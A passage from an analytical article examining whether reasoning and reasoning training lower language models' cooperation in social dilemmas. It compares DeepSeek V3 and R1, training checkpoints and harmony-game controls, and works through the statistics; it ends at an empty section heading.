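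The same calculation works for the 2017 replication. About 34% of the people under time pressure decided within ten seconds, as did 7.5% of those who were supposed to wait. Dividing the −0.37-point difference in contributions by the 26.6-percentage-point difference in quick decisions gives an effect of −1.4 points for deciding quickly. Leaving out the people who broke the time limits had given an effect of +10.4 points.

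The estimate is unreliable if the effort setting barely changes the amount of reasoning. If high effort added 50 tokens instead of 1,500, a chance difference of 3 points in cooperation would become an estimated effect of 60 points per 1,000 tokens. Small effects also take many runs to detect. In the invented example, the experimenter would need well over 1,000 runs at each setting to distinguish the 3-point fall from chance.

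### Does the setting act only through length?

The Wald estimator attributes the whole change in cooperation to the extra tokens. This is correct only if the effort setting affects the choice solely through the length of the reasoning, an assumption economists call the exclusion restriction. No statistical test can fully confirm this assumption, and there are good reasons to doubt it here.

The model may respond to the effort setting itself. Anthropic's software writes the effort value into the prompt, and the value affects the visible answer and any tool use as well as the thinking. If a model has learned in training to behave differently at different effort levels, the level could influence its choice even when two reasoning traces are equally long.

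Effort can also change what a model does with its reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programming tasks in which the correct solution was sometimes available in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at "xhigh", a level above high. Models also checked their own work more at higher effort. In a public goods game, higher effort might similarly lead a model to recall the textbook solution or recheck which option gives it the higher payoff. Cooperation might then fall because of the content of the extra reasoning rather than its length.

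When all the players are copies of one model at the same reasoning effort, as in the o3-mini runs, changing the effort also changes the opponents' behaviour. An experimenter can avoid this by varying one agent's effort and holding the others fixed.

If the exclusion restriction fails, the numerator of the Wald formula is still a fair estimate of how cooperation changes when someone chooses high effort over low. That estimate is enough for a company deciding which setting to use, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from longer reasoning.

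Experimenters can directly control how long a model reasons if its weights are public. In the mathematics experiments of *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the software added the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop reasoning too early, and ended the reasoning when it reached the budget. This method, called budget forcing, would keep the length of reasoning nearly the same in every run of a social dilemma.

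Budget forcing also has side effects. Adding "Wait" may suggest to the model that its first conclusion was wrong, much like asking GPT-4o to take a second look. Ending the reasoning early may stop the model after it has compared its own payoffs but before it has considered later rounds. Effort settings have different flaws, so if both methods showed a similar fall in cooperation per 1,000 tokens in the same model and game, it would be much harder to attribute the fall to the effort label or to "Wait".

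## What do DeepSeek-V3 and R1 show?

DeepSeek has published that it trained both its ordinary chat model, V3, and its reasoning model, R1, from the same pretrained model, V3-Base, so they have the same size, architecture and pretraining data. This makes them a better-matched pair than GPT-4o and o1, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether V3 or R1 is more cooperative.

### Two branches from one base

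V3-Base has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, then trained it further in three ways.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only with reinforcement learning, on problems with checkable answers. It trained R1 by alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the large round of imitation between R1's two stages of reinforcement learning used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. To get the reasoning examples, DeepSeek had the model from the first reinforcement learning stage write solutions and kept the correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that this round of imitation started again from V3-Base. R1 therefore learned from the earlier model's solutions without inheriting its weights.

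V3 had its own post-training, which included material from R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes fine-tuning on 1.5 million examples, followed by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek started with answers from an internal version of R1, which were accurate but too long and poorly formatted. It trained specialist models on both these answers and ordinary ones, until the specialists could reflect and check their work more concisely. The specialists then generated the examples for V3.

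V3 also helped to train R1. It edited R1's early reasoning examples, judged some of its answers, and labelled the 66,000 pairs of responses used for R1's helpfulness reward. R1's training included part of V3's fine-tuning data too.

V3 and R1 were therefore trained from the same base model, and V3 isn't b₀ in the earlier notation, the version of R1 without reasoning training. DeepSeek made new preference data for R1, but it built on V3's methods and used a similar mix of prompts and response pairs, so a difference in preference training is a less likely explanation for any gap. However, V3's training included material from R1. V3 solved 39.2% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 79.8% for R1. If reasoning training lowers cooperation, V3 may already have lost some, and the gap between V3 and R1 would understate the effect.

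### In single decisions, R1 gives less

Li and Shirado ran both models 100 times in each of their six games.

| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: gives | 3% | 0% |
| Public goods: contributes | 23% | 0% |
| Dictator: average share given | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Ultimatum: smallest share accepted | 10.0% | 21.9% |
| Second-party: punishes | 90% | 79% |
| Third-party: punishes | 95% | 100% |

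The prisoner's dilemma provides almost no information about the difference between the models. V3 gave three times and R1 never did, which yields a p-value of about 0.25 on Fisher's exact test, and V3's rate could have fallen by at most 3 points. The 23-point fall in the public goods game is too large to be chance, although R1's rate is zero there too.

The dictator game gives the best estimate because neither model's average gift is near the minimum or maximum. R1 gave 21 fewer points out of 100 than V3, with a margin of error of about 1 point. R1's average and standard deviation are close to what they would be if it gave 30 points in three quarters of its runs and 20 in the rest, so it seems to have given moderately less than V3 in nearly every run. In contrast, o1 gave nothing in some runs and about half in the others.

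R1 demanded twice as much as V3 in the ultimatum game and punished in every run of the third-party game, so it wasn't simply maximising its own points. A player who did that would accept any positive offer and never give up points to punish someone on a stranger's behalf.

V3 cooperated far less than the other four non-reasoning entries in the study, which gave their points in 95% to 100% of prisoner's dilemmas. Perhaps this was because of the reasoning examples in its training, or because it worked through the payoffs in its visible reply. Either way, reasoning would have affected both V3 and R1. But V3 also gave away almost half its points in the dictator game, so its training hadn't made it selfish in general.

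### Over ten rounds, R1 cooperates slightly more

In Affonso's repeated games, R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time and V3 31.0%. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, if the trials are independent. It is the largest difference among the study's three pairs of standard and thinking models. R1 and V3 are also the only pair in which the thinking model cooperated more, and the only pair of separately trained models.

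The models' responses to their opponents show where the extra cooperation comes from.

| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the opponent cooperated | 54.8% | 50.7% |
| Cooperates after the opponent defected | 8.8% | 22.8% |
| Share of these rounds in which the opponent had just cooperated | 46% | 53% |

R1 was slightly less likely than V3 to cooperate after its opponent cooperated, but much more likely to cooperate after its opponent defected. This could be forgiveness, or R1's choices may have depended less on what its opponent did.

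R1's opponents also cooperated more than V3's did. R1's leniency may have encouraged them, or R1 may have faced a more cooperative mix of opponents, since the models' trial counts differ. If each model's opponents had cooperated exactly half the time, the rates in the table imply that R1 would have cooperated 36.8% of the time and V3 31.8%. That would shrink R1's lead in these rounds from about 8 percentage points to 5. If opponents had cooperated more than about 77% of the time, the same rates would make V3 the more cooperative model.

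### R1 in the trust game

*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) tested R1 in a different trust game from the one in *The Memory Curse*. In each of ten rounds, a sender has $10 and can send any part of it to a receiver. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the receiver can return some of it. Here the receiver was a program that always returned nothing, half or everything.

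If the receiver returns a fraction f of the tripled money, a sender who sends x dollars ends the round with

10 − x + 3fx

The sender therefore earns more by sending more whenever f, the fraction the receiver returns, is above one third. A selfish sender should send all $10 to a receiver who returns half, so the game mainly measures whether a model will take a risk to find out how the receiver behaves.

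Each model was prompted to be profit-maximising, helpful or risk-seeking. The study reports earnings, which the formula converts into the average number of dollars sent per round.

| Instruction and share returned | R1 | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising, nothing | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Profit-maximising, half | 7.0 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Profit-maximising, everything | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
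| Helpful, everything | 8.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| Risk-seeking, nothing | 4.3 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 10.0 |

When told to maximise profit, R1 showed far more trust than OpenAI's two small reasoning models, which sent almost nothing, too little to reveal that the receiver was generous. But the instruction matters a great deal. When told to be helpful, o3-mini sent slightly more than R1. When told to seek risk, it sent everything, round after round, to a receiver who returned nothing.

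The written reasoning fits these results. In one first-round explanation, an OpenAI model called the ten-round game "one-shot" and kept its money. (The paper attributes this passage to o1-mini in one place and o3-mini in another.) R1 reasoned that a rational receiver would keep everything in the last round, which could undermine trust in earlier rounds too, but it then considered testing the receiver with a small amount. In one case, R1 decided that it would probably face a new receiver each round, even though the prompt said the receiver would stay the same. It still sent the full $10 because it recalled that people in such experiments often return more than a third.

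The experiment didn't include V3, so it can't show whether reasoning made R1 more or less trusting than V3. But it is evidence against the idea that all reasoning models distrust others, since R1 sent more than the non-reasoning GPT-4o-mini to receivers who returned money. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to think step by step, they found no detectable change in how much it sent.

### Can these results be reconciled?

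V3 and R1 hardly differ in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma because of a floor effect, meaning that both cooperate so rarely that there is little room for a difference. A floor effect can't explain why R1 gave much less than V3 in the dictator game, where giving wasn't near the minimum, or why R1 cooperated more than V3 in Affonso's games.

The number of rounds is a better explanation. R1's lead over V3 in Affonso's games comes from rounds that follow a defection, and a single decision has no such rounds. After an opponent cooperated, R1 was slightly less cooperative than V3, as it was in Li and Shirado's games. R1 could therefore cooperate less at the start and also retaliate less later.

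This would explain the change in which model is ahead, but not why R1 cooperated in none of Li and Shirado's 200 runs and in more than a third of Affonso's rounds. Affonso describes R1's cooperation as flat over the ten rounds, which suggests that R1 cooperated fairly often in round one, before it had any history to respond to. Knowing that nine more rounds would follow may have been enough reason to cooperate. R1's reasoning in the trust game included this as a possible reason to take a chance early on. Affonso's dataset is public, so anyone could compare V3 and R1 in the first round alone, which is the closest match to Li and Shirado's single decision.

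The payoffs in the two studies are too similar to explain much. One way to compare prisoner's dilemmas is to divide the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. Li and Shirado's game scores 0.33, and Affonso's four versions range from 0.25 to 0.40. However, Affonso's average covers ten games, and some aren't standard social dilemmas. In one, players gain from going to a bar only if it isn't crowded.

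Wording could matter more. Li and Shirado always made Option A the cooperative choice, but V3 and R1 didn't simply favour or avoid that label, since both rarely chose it in the cooperation games and usually chose it when it meant punishing. But Li and Shirado used a system prompt telling the model that it was in a study, while Affonso used none. DeepSeek warns that R1 is sensitive to prompts. V3 appears to be too, since it rarely cooperated in Li and Shirado's cooperation games but contributed an average of 14.3 of its 20 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game.

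The studies may have tested different versions of the models. DeepSeek has released updates under the R1 name, and *RLCascadeRouter* lists a model as DeepSeek-R1 but describes a later version, R1-0528. Li and Shirado's appendix and Affonso's catalogue name the models only as V3 and R1. If one study used an updated version, a change in training could explain part of the disagreement.

Both studies also ran the models through other companies. Li and Shirado used Together AI with its default settings, and Affonso used OpenRouter with a temperature of 1. Hosts can differ in their defaults and in how far they compress a model's weights. Temperature alone is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to be more than four times higher to raise V3's cooperation from 3% to 31% when it answers directly. The effect of compression is harder to predict.

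An experimenter could separate most of these explanations by running dated versions of both models on the same host, using each study's prompts. If R1 gives less than V3 under Li and Shirado's prompts but cooperates more under Affonso's, the games or their wording explain the disagreement. If the same model is more cooperative under both sets of prompts, the disagreement probably came from the versions or the hosting.

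### What R1-Zero would add

V3-Base and R1-Zero are much closer to the before-and-after pair w₀ and w₁ than V3 and R1 are, because they differ only by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without V3's chat examples or a reward model trained on preferences. *DeepSeek* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company released R1-Zero's weights in January 2025.

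If R1-Zero cooperated much less than V3-Base, preference training couldn't be the reason. Li and Shirado suggest that models learn to compete because their training rewards beating others. R1-Zero's training included competition problems, but the model solved them without an opponent, so the same result would also show that a model can become less cooperative without practice at beating anyone.

The comparison has practical difficulties. V3-Base continues text and hasn't learned to answer as an assistant, so its replies may not contain a clear choice. An experimenter could give both models the template that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero and measure the probability of each option. R1-Zero sometimes mixes English and Chinese, and in one test it followed the instructions in only 46.6% of the prompts, compared with 83.3% for R1, so the experimenter would need to report how many answers were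 unusable. A result from R1-Zero also might not hold for R1, which had a great deal of other training.

### DeepSeek's hybrid models

DeepSeek's later models allow a cleaner test of the inference effect. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, for example, can answer with or without thinking, so an experimenter can compare the two modes without changing the weights, the version or the host.

The most useful test would compare V3.1-Terminus with thinking on and off, both in single decisions and in rounds that follow a defection. If thinking made the model give less in the dictator game but cooperate more after an opponent defects, then reasoning while answering could produce both of the patterns found with V3 and R1. If the model behaved the same in both modes, training or hosting would become a more likely explanation for the differences between V3 and R1. Because the test only switches thinking on and off,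 it would not measure the effect of training.

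## Does the change come from training rather than from thinking?

Separating the effect of training from the effect of thinking requires all four cooperation rates set out at the start. In this two-by-two design, a model plays the same game before and after reasoning training, and each version answers directly in some runs and reasons first in others.

### How to read the four cells

The rates below are invented. Each row is a different way the world could be.

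| Invented cooperation rates | Before training, direct | Before training, reasons first | After training, direct | After training, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only thinking matters | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Only training matters | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Each has its own effect | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Only the combination matters | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

A researcher who measured only the first and last columns would find a fall of 40 percentage points in every row. The two middle columns show where that fall comes from. In the first three rows, the interaction is zero because thinking changes the rate by the same amount before and after training. In the last row, thinking lowers the rate only after training, so the interaction is (40 − 80) − (80 − 80) = −40 points.

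Measuring an interaction takes more runs than measuring a simple difference, because it combines the sampling error of four rates rather than two. With 100 runs per cell and rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points for a difference between two cells and about 20 for the interaction. With 400 runs per cell, the margin for the interaction falls to about 10 points.

If an experiment compares a pretrained model with the finished product, the difference includes the effect of learning to follow instructions as well as the effect of reasoning training. A better baseline is the version from just before reasoning training began, which the developer had already taught to follow instructions.

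Existing studies fill some of the cells. The table shows contribution rates in public goods games. The first four rows come from Li and Shirado. The fifth comes from *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which followed models through their training, and the last comes from a fine-tuning experiment in *The Memory Curse*.

| Models | Before, direct | Before, reasons first | After, direct | After, reasons first |
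|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no steps or fifteen | 96% | 33% | – | – |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | – | – | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | – | – | 99% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | – | – | 64% | 0% |
| Seven small models, average | – | 59.8% | – | 42.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 50.3% | – | 99.9% |

No row is complete, and a missing rate can't be filled in from another row because the rows differ in model, payoffs and number of rounds. The type of training also differs, since most of the seven small models had ordinary post-training and Mistral-7B had a short course of imitation training.

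### Seven models at three stages of training

Some developers publish a checkpoint lineage, a series of saved versions of one model from successive stages of training. Liu and colleagues took three checkpoints from each of seven lineages, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The first, called the base checkpoint, has had only pretraining. The second was also trained on examples of good answers, and the third was trained further with preferences or rewards.

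All the players in each game were copies of the same model, a setup called self-play. The experimenters ran five 200-round games at each of 84 payoff settings. In the prompt, they told the agents that there was a 99% chance of another round and that they should maximise their long-run points. Agents could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. Every checkpoint wrote a rationale before choosing, so the experiment measures how training affects models that reason first, not models that answer directly.

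Three of the seven games are versions of the public goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma. The others are:

- a common-pool game, in which players choose how much to take from a shared resource, and each unit is worth less as the group takes more
- a donation game, in which a player can pay to give points to two others
- the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost
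- an assurance game, in which joining a project pays more than staying out, but only if enough players join

When forty rounds were visible, the trained checkpoints cooperated less on average than the base models in all six two-action games. The table shows every one of these games except the trust game, with results averaged over the seven lineages and each game's payoff settings.

| Game | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
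|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58.2% | 37.7% | 37.0% |
| Common pool | 64.9% | 30.6% | 23.5% |
| Donation | 53.8% | 13.9% | 9.7% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 75.6% | 46.9% | 39.7% |
| Assurance | 86.8% | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| Average | 67.9% | 41.1% | 37.6% |

The rates were 59.8%, 43.2% and 42.2% when each point contributed in the public goods game returned 0.8 to its giver, the highest return tested.

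The five-game average fell by 30 points, and about 27 of those were lost during training on demonstrations, before any training with preferences or rewards. So reinforcement learning isn't the main cause of the decline in these lineages. Reasoning training could still be a cause, because demonstrations can include worked reasoning, as they did for R1.

The same pattern appears when the models see a longer history. Showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation in the six games by 1.2 points for base models, 8.1 points after training on demonstrations and 10.9 points after the last training stage. Demonstration training therefore made the decline 6.9 points larger. With only seven lineages, the margin of error for this difference is about 6.8 points, so the interval barely excludes zero. In one lineage, InternLM2, cooperation fell less in the trained checkpoints than in the base model.

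### What the averages hide

The individual lineages disagree about the public goods game. These are the contribution rates at a return of 0.8.

| Lineage | Base | After demonstrations | After last stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.8% | 40.7% | 34.1% | Preferences |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.6% | 35.6% | 3.8% | Mathematics rewards |
| Tülu 3, from Llama 3.1 | 98.5% | 50.6% | 45.4% | Preferences |
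| Zephyr, from Mistral | 47.9% | 56.8% | 90.6% | Preferences |
| InternLM2 | 36.9% | 46.4% | 54.4% | Human feedback |
| OLMo 3 | 20.3% | 8.5% | 16.1% | Preferences |
| Nemotron-Cascade, from Qwen3 | 16.8% | 63.9% | 50.7% | Human feedback |

Demonstrations lowered contributions in four lineages and raised them in three. Contributions fell by 16.6 points on average, but if we treat these seven lineages as a sample of possible lineages, the margin of error is about 38 points. The public goods results alone can't establish that post-training usually lowers cooperation.

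The three largest falls all start from base models that contributed at least 98% of the time, whether a contributed point returned 0.4 or 0.8 to its giver. This suggests that those models weren't considering how much they would lose by contributing. The Mistral base model contributed about 48% of the time at every return, roughly what a coin toss would give.

SmolLM2's base model is especially odd. It took the cooperative action at least 99% of the time in all five games in the earlier table, but in the traveler's dilemma it claimed only about 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that always picked the first option would behave this way if the cooperative action came first in the five games and the lowest claim came first in the traveler's dilemma. *The Memory Curse*, whose framework Liu and colleagues partly reuse, numbers its options in that order.

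If some base models do tend to pick the first option, part of the fall in cooperation after demonstrations comes from losing that tendency rather than from becoming less generous. This would also explain the one exception among the seven games, the traveler's dilemma, where higher claims count as more cooperation. Average claims there rose from 39.5 for base models to 67.1 after demonstrations. Shuffling the options would test this explanation.

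The habit can't explain every fall in cooperation. OLMo's base model clearly responds to payoffs, since it volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering took the least from its payoff and 30% when it took the most. Its average cooperation rate over the five games still fell from 42% to 26% after demonstrations.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

DeepSeekMath comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning rewards. DeepSeek trained the model's last checkpoint with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The training method compares a group of attempts, and DeepSeek later used it for R1. The rates are again averages with forty rounds visible.

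| Game | Base | After demonstrations | After mathematics rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Common pool | 91% | 59% | 22% |
| Donation | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 97% | 41% | 14% |
| Assurance | 99% | 82% | 75% |
| Average | 96% | 45% | 24% |

The first step, from the base model to training on demonstrations, may be partly an artefact of the base model's indifference to payoffs. The second step is harder to dismiss, because both checkpoints could already follow instructions and average cooperation still fell by about 22 points. If this result is typical, a model can become less cooperative without any practice at competing. But both checkpoints wrote rationales, so the later one may have cooperated less only because it reasoned differently. Nobody can tell from these games whether it would also cooperate less when answering directly.

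The result was different for Nemotron-Cascade, an 8-billion-weight model from Nvidia, which Liu and colleagues tested at seven training checkpoints. The table shows its average cooperation in the six two-action games, with slightly different payoffs from those in the main experiment. In the single decisions, the prompt mentioned neither past nor future rounds.

| Training just completed | Single decision | Two rounds visible | Forty rounds visible |
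|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% |
| Demonstrations | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
| Human preferences | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| Following instructions | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| Mathematics | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Programming | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| Repairing software | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics hardly changed cooperation. It rose by 1.6 points (margin of error about 3) when agents saw forty rounds and fell by 2.7 points (margin about 2) in single decisions. Training on programming had a clearer effect, lowering cooperation by 6 points when agents saw two rounds. But the largest change at forty rounds came from a stage that rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its responses. That stage, which Nvidia ran with thinking off, raised cooperation by 17 points.

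With forty rounds visible, cooperation is almost the same at the first and last checkpoints (54.5% and 54.3%), but in between it fell by 16 points and then rose by 19. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would wrongly suggest that post-training had no effect.

It isn't clear why mathematics training had such different effects in the two lineages. In DeepSeekMath it came straight after demonstrations, while in Nemotron-Cascade it followed two other rounds of reinforcement learning. Nemotron's demonstrations also included reasoning, so the model may have become less cooperative then, leaving less room for a further drop. Single-decision cooperation did fall by 19 points after the demonstrations, but the demonstrations also covered general dialogue, programming and other subjects.

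Nemotron-Cascade can answer with or without thinking, so an experimenter could learn more by running its checkpoints from just before and just after mathematics training in both modes. This would cover all four combinations of training and thinking. The result would still come from one small model. DeepSeekMath is the only one of the seven main lineages whose last training stage rewarded mathematics, and V3 and R1 have more than eighty times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment.

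### Teaching a model to think about the future

*The Memory Curse* tested whether different reasoning could make a model more cooperative. The experimenters collected rationales that six models had written in a three-player public goods game and kept those that discussed the future. They used another model, Llama-3.3-70B, to score 12,000 of these for forward-looking content, coherence and attention to the actual history. They then filtered the rationales further, removed near-duplicates, and trained Mistral-7B on the remaining 1,751 examples.

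The table gives cooperation rates when agents reasoned first and could see eighty past rounds.

| Game | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

The public goods result is unusual because it fills three of the four cells. The third is Mistral's 100% contribution rate when it answered directly before fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't give the rate for the fine-tuned model answering directly, but that rate can't be above 100%, so

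interaction ≥ (99.9 − 100) − (50.3 − 100) = 49.6 points

Reasoning had halved contributions before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning removed that drop. Whatever the missing rate is, the effect of reasoning changed by about 50 points or more. The experimenters ran the fine-tuned model on different software, which could account for a little of this change. So an effect of reasoning measured in one model may not hold for the same model after more training.

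What Mistral learned is less certain. The experimenters selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate, and the talk about the future may have made no difference.

The paper answers that the training carried over to games with other labels for the cooperative action. This argument is weak for the trust game, where the cooperative action is labeled A0, as in the training examples. The traveler's dilemma, where the cooperative claim is A3, is better evidence, but 12% to 25% of runs at some history lengths collapsed into low claims. A model could also learn a general rule, such as "choose what is best for everyone", without learning to think ahead. Training a second copy on cooperative rationales that never mention the future would separate these explanations.

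### Training on economics and on the games themselves

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) trained one version of GPT-4o on examples of reasoning that maximised its own payoff, and another on examples that also considered what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Each version then set prices as one of two competing firms.

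When the prompt implicitly encouraged the firms to collude, the original GPT-4o set prices close to a monopolist's, the selfish version set lower prices, and the moral version set the lowest. Cooperation between the firms here means high prices at their customers' expense, so the moral version cooperated least with its rival. Both versions started from the same model and were trained by the same method, so the difference between them comes from the content of the training examples. Comparing models only by whether they had "reasoning training" would not reveal this effect.

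In *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), Zhou, Wang and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They trained it on economics problems, first with 868 worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning, and tested it in games it hadn't seen. In each of 20 prisoner's dilemmas, the model played a copy of itself, and the researchers counted how often the pair reached the Nash equilibrium, in which both defect.

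| Model | Both players defect |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no reasoning training | 85% |
| Model trained to imitate R1 | 95% |
| After worked economics solutions | 100% |
| After reinforcement learning on economics | 100% |

The trend is a rise from 17 games out of 20 to 20 out of 20, which is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.23). The ordinary model already defected most of the time, so cooperation had little room to fall (a floor effect). The training problems also included questions about equilibria in games, so a rise in equilibrium play couldn't be attributed to training on mathematics or programming alone.

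Zhou and colleagues also had the models play against GPT-4o-mini. The ordinary Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, won none of its ten prisoner's dilemma matches, while the model trained to imitate R1 won all ten, as did both later versions. A player can only finish ahead in this game by defecting more often than its opponent. The gap is too large to be chance, but it appears before any economics training. It is also a model-swap comparison, because DeepSeek didn't build the R1 imitator from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

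Training on the dilemmas themselves has a much clearer effect. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves, rewarding them for their results. All of them came to play greedily in every game, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they had at first earned more than greedy players would. This fits Li and Shirado's suggestion that models learn to compete in training, but R1's training had no opponent.

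### A test with published checkpoints

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning methods its base model already has. The researchers found patterns in a base model's internal activity that produce particular reasoning steps, and used a thinking model to decide when to trigger them. If this also holds in games, reinforcement learning should change cooperation mainly when the model reasons, and its direct answers should stay about as cooperative as before. That would match the last row of the invented table at the start, where only the combination of training and reasoning matters.

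Suitable checkpoints already exist. *Entertain, then Cancel*, a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", used the OLMo-3 RL-Zero series, which applies reinforcement learning to one base model in five separate runs. The runs reward mathematics, programming, instruction following, general tasks or a mixture, and the study scored six checkpoints from each. An experimenter could have the base model and these 30 checkpoints play a public goods game with shuffled options, answering both directly and after reasoning. If cooperation fell in the mathematics run but not in the instruction-following run, the cause would be what the run rewarded, not reinforcement learning in general.

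## Does reasoning make a model less cooperative, or more responsive to payoffs?

Two models could both give away their 100 points in every prisoner's dilemma, a cooperation rate of 100%, for different reasons. The first picks whichever option sounds helpful, regardless of the payoffs. The second works out that it will lose 100 points by giving, and gives anyway because its partner gains 200. If both start keeping their points when they reason, both rates fall to zero. The first model may only have started taking the payoffs into account, but the second already did, so its goal must have changed.

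Here, a model understands a game if its choices depend on the payoffs in the right way. Its disposition is what it tries to increase, such as its own points or the group's. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning often leads models to "individually rational but collectively harmful strategies", and Li and Shirado also describe the change as a turn towards individual rationality. Those descriptions apply equally well to a generous model that became selfish and to an inattentive model that started taking the payoffs into account.

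### Two control games

An experiment can test whether reasoning makes a model less cooperative or more responsive to payoffs by changing the payoffs so that cooperating is also the selfish choice. Let R be a player's payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T when the player defects on a cooperator, and S when the player cooperates with a defector. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) classifies two-player games by the signs of T − R and S − P. In a prisoner's dilemma, T − R is positive and S − P is negative, so defecting always gives the higher payoff. In a harmony game the signs are reversed, so cooperating always gives the higher payoff. De Melo and colleagues used these payoffs.

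| | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 5 | 8 |
| Cooperates, partner defects (S) | 2 | 7 |
| Defects, partner cooperates (T) | 7 | 7 |
| Both defect (P) | 3 | 3 |
| T − R | +2 | −1 |
| S − P | −1 | +4 |

A purely selfish model that understands the harmony game should cooperate in every round.

The other control keeps the dilemma but swaps the labels, so that "defect" becomes the mutually beneficial option and "cooperate" the selfish one. A model that chooses based on the payoffs should then pick the opposite label.

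Suppose reasoning makes a model defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The table shows which label the model would pick without reasoning and then with it, under each of three explanations.

| What reasoning does | Dilemma | Harmony game | Flipped dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a habit of picking "cooperate" with maximising its own points | cooperate → defect | cooperate → cooperate | cooperate → cooperate |
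| Replaces concern for the group's points with concern for its own | cooperate → defect | cooperate → cooperate | defect → cooperate |
| Replaces a habit of picking "cooperate" with the textbook answer, "defect" | cooperate → defect | cooperate → defect | cooperate → defect |

The dilemma column is the same in every row, so an experiment with only a dilemma can't distinguish the explanations. The control games can, but they don't show what goal a model had when it was ignoring the payoffs. In the top row, the model may already have had the goal of earning points for itself and needed reasoning only to work out how, or reasoning may have given it both the goal and the understanding. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to state a goal in the prompt.

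### When selfishness and cooperation agree

In de Melo and colleagues' harmony game, the reasoning models cooperated 100% of the time, while the older, non-reasoning models cooperated only about 60% of the time. The older models reacted to the partner's reputation, strategy and facial expression, none of which should have mattered. They mostly cooperated with generous partners and often defected on exploitative ones. Claude 3.5 explained one defection by saying that defecting guaranteed at least 7 points, but it would have earned only 3 if the partner had defected too. GPT-5.2 wrote that cooperating "strictly dominates" and listed the four payoffs correctly.

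The ordinary cooperation rate would not have shown this difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.5 cooperated 56.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 56.7%, but only Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in every round of the harmony game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the reasoning models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with exploitative ones, so a habit of always cooperating can't explain their 100% cooperation in the harmony game.

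Models that understand the payoffs equally well can still have different goals. In the last round of the 20-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more and the partner can no longer retaliate. Against generous partners, GPT-5.2 defected in all 90 of its last rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90, and Gemini 3 cooperated in 55. Claude may have given weight to the partner's points or followed a rule of repaying kindness. It probably didn't misunderstand the payoffs, given its record in the harmony game.

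Reasoning may not have produced the better understanding, since the newer models cooperated almost as consistently at minimum reasoning effort. De Melo and colleagues also tested six open models, including "thinking" models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba that reason before they answer. None of the six cooperated in every round of the harmony game, which is the easiest version of the problem.

### Swapping the labels

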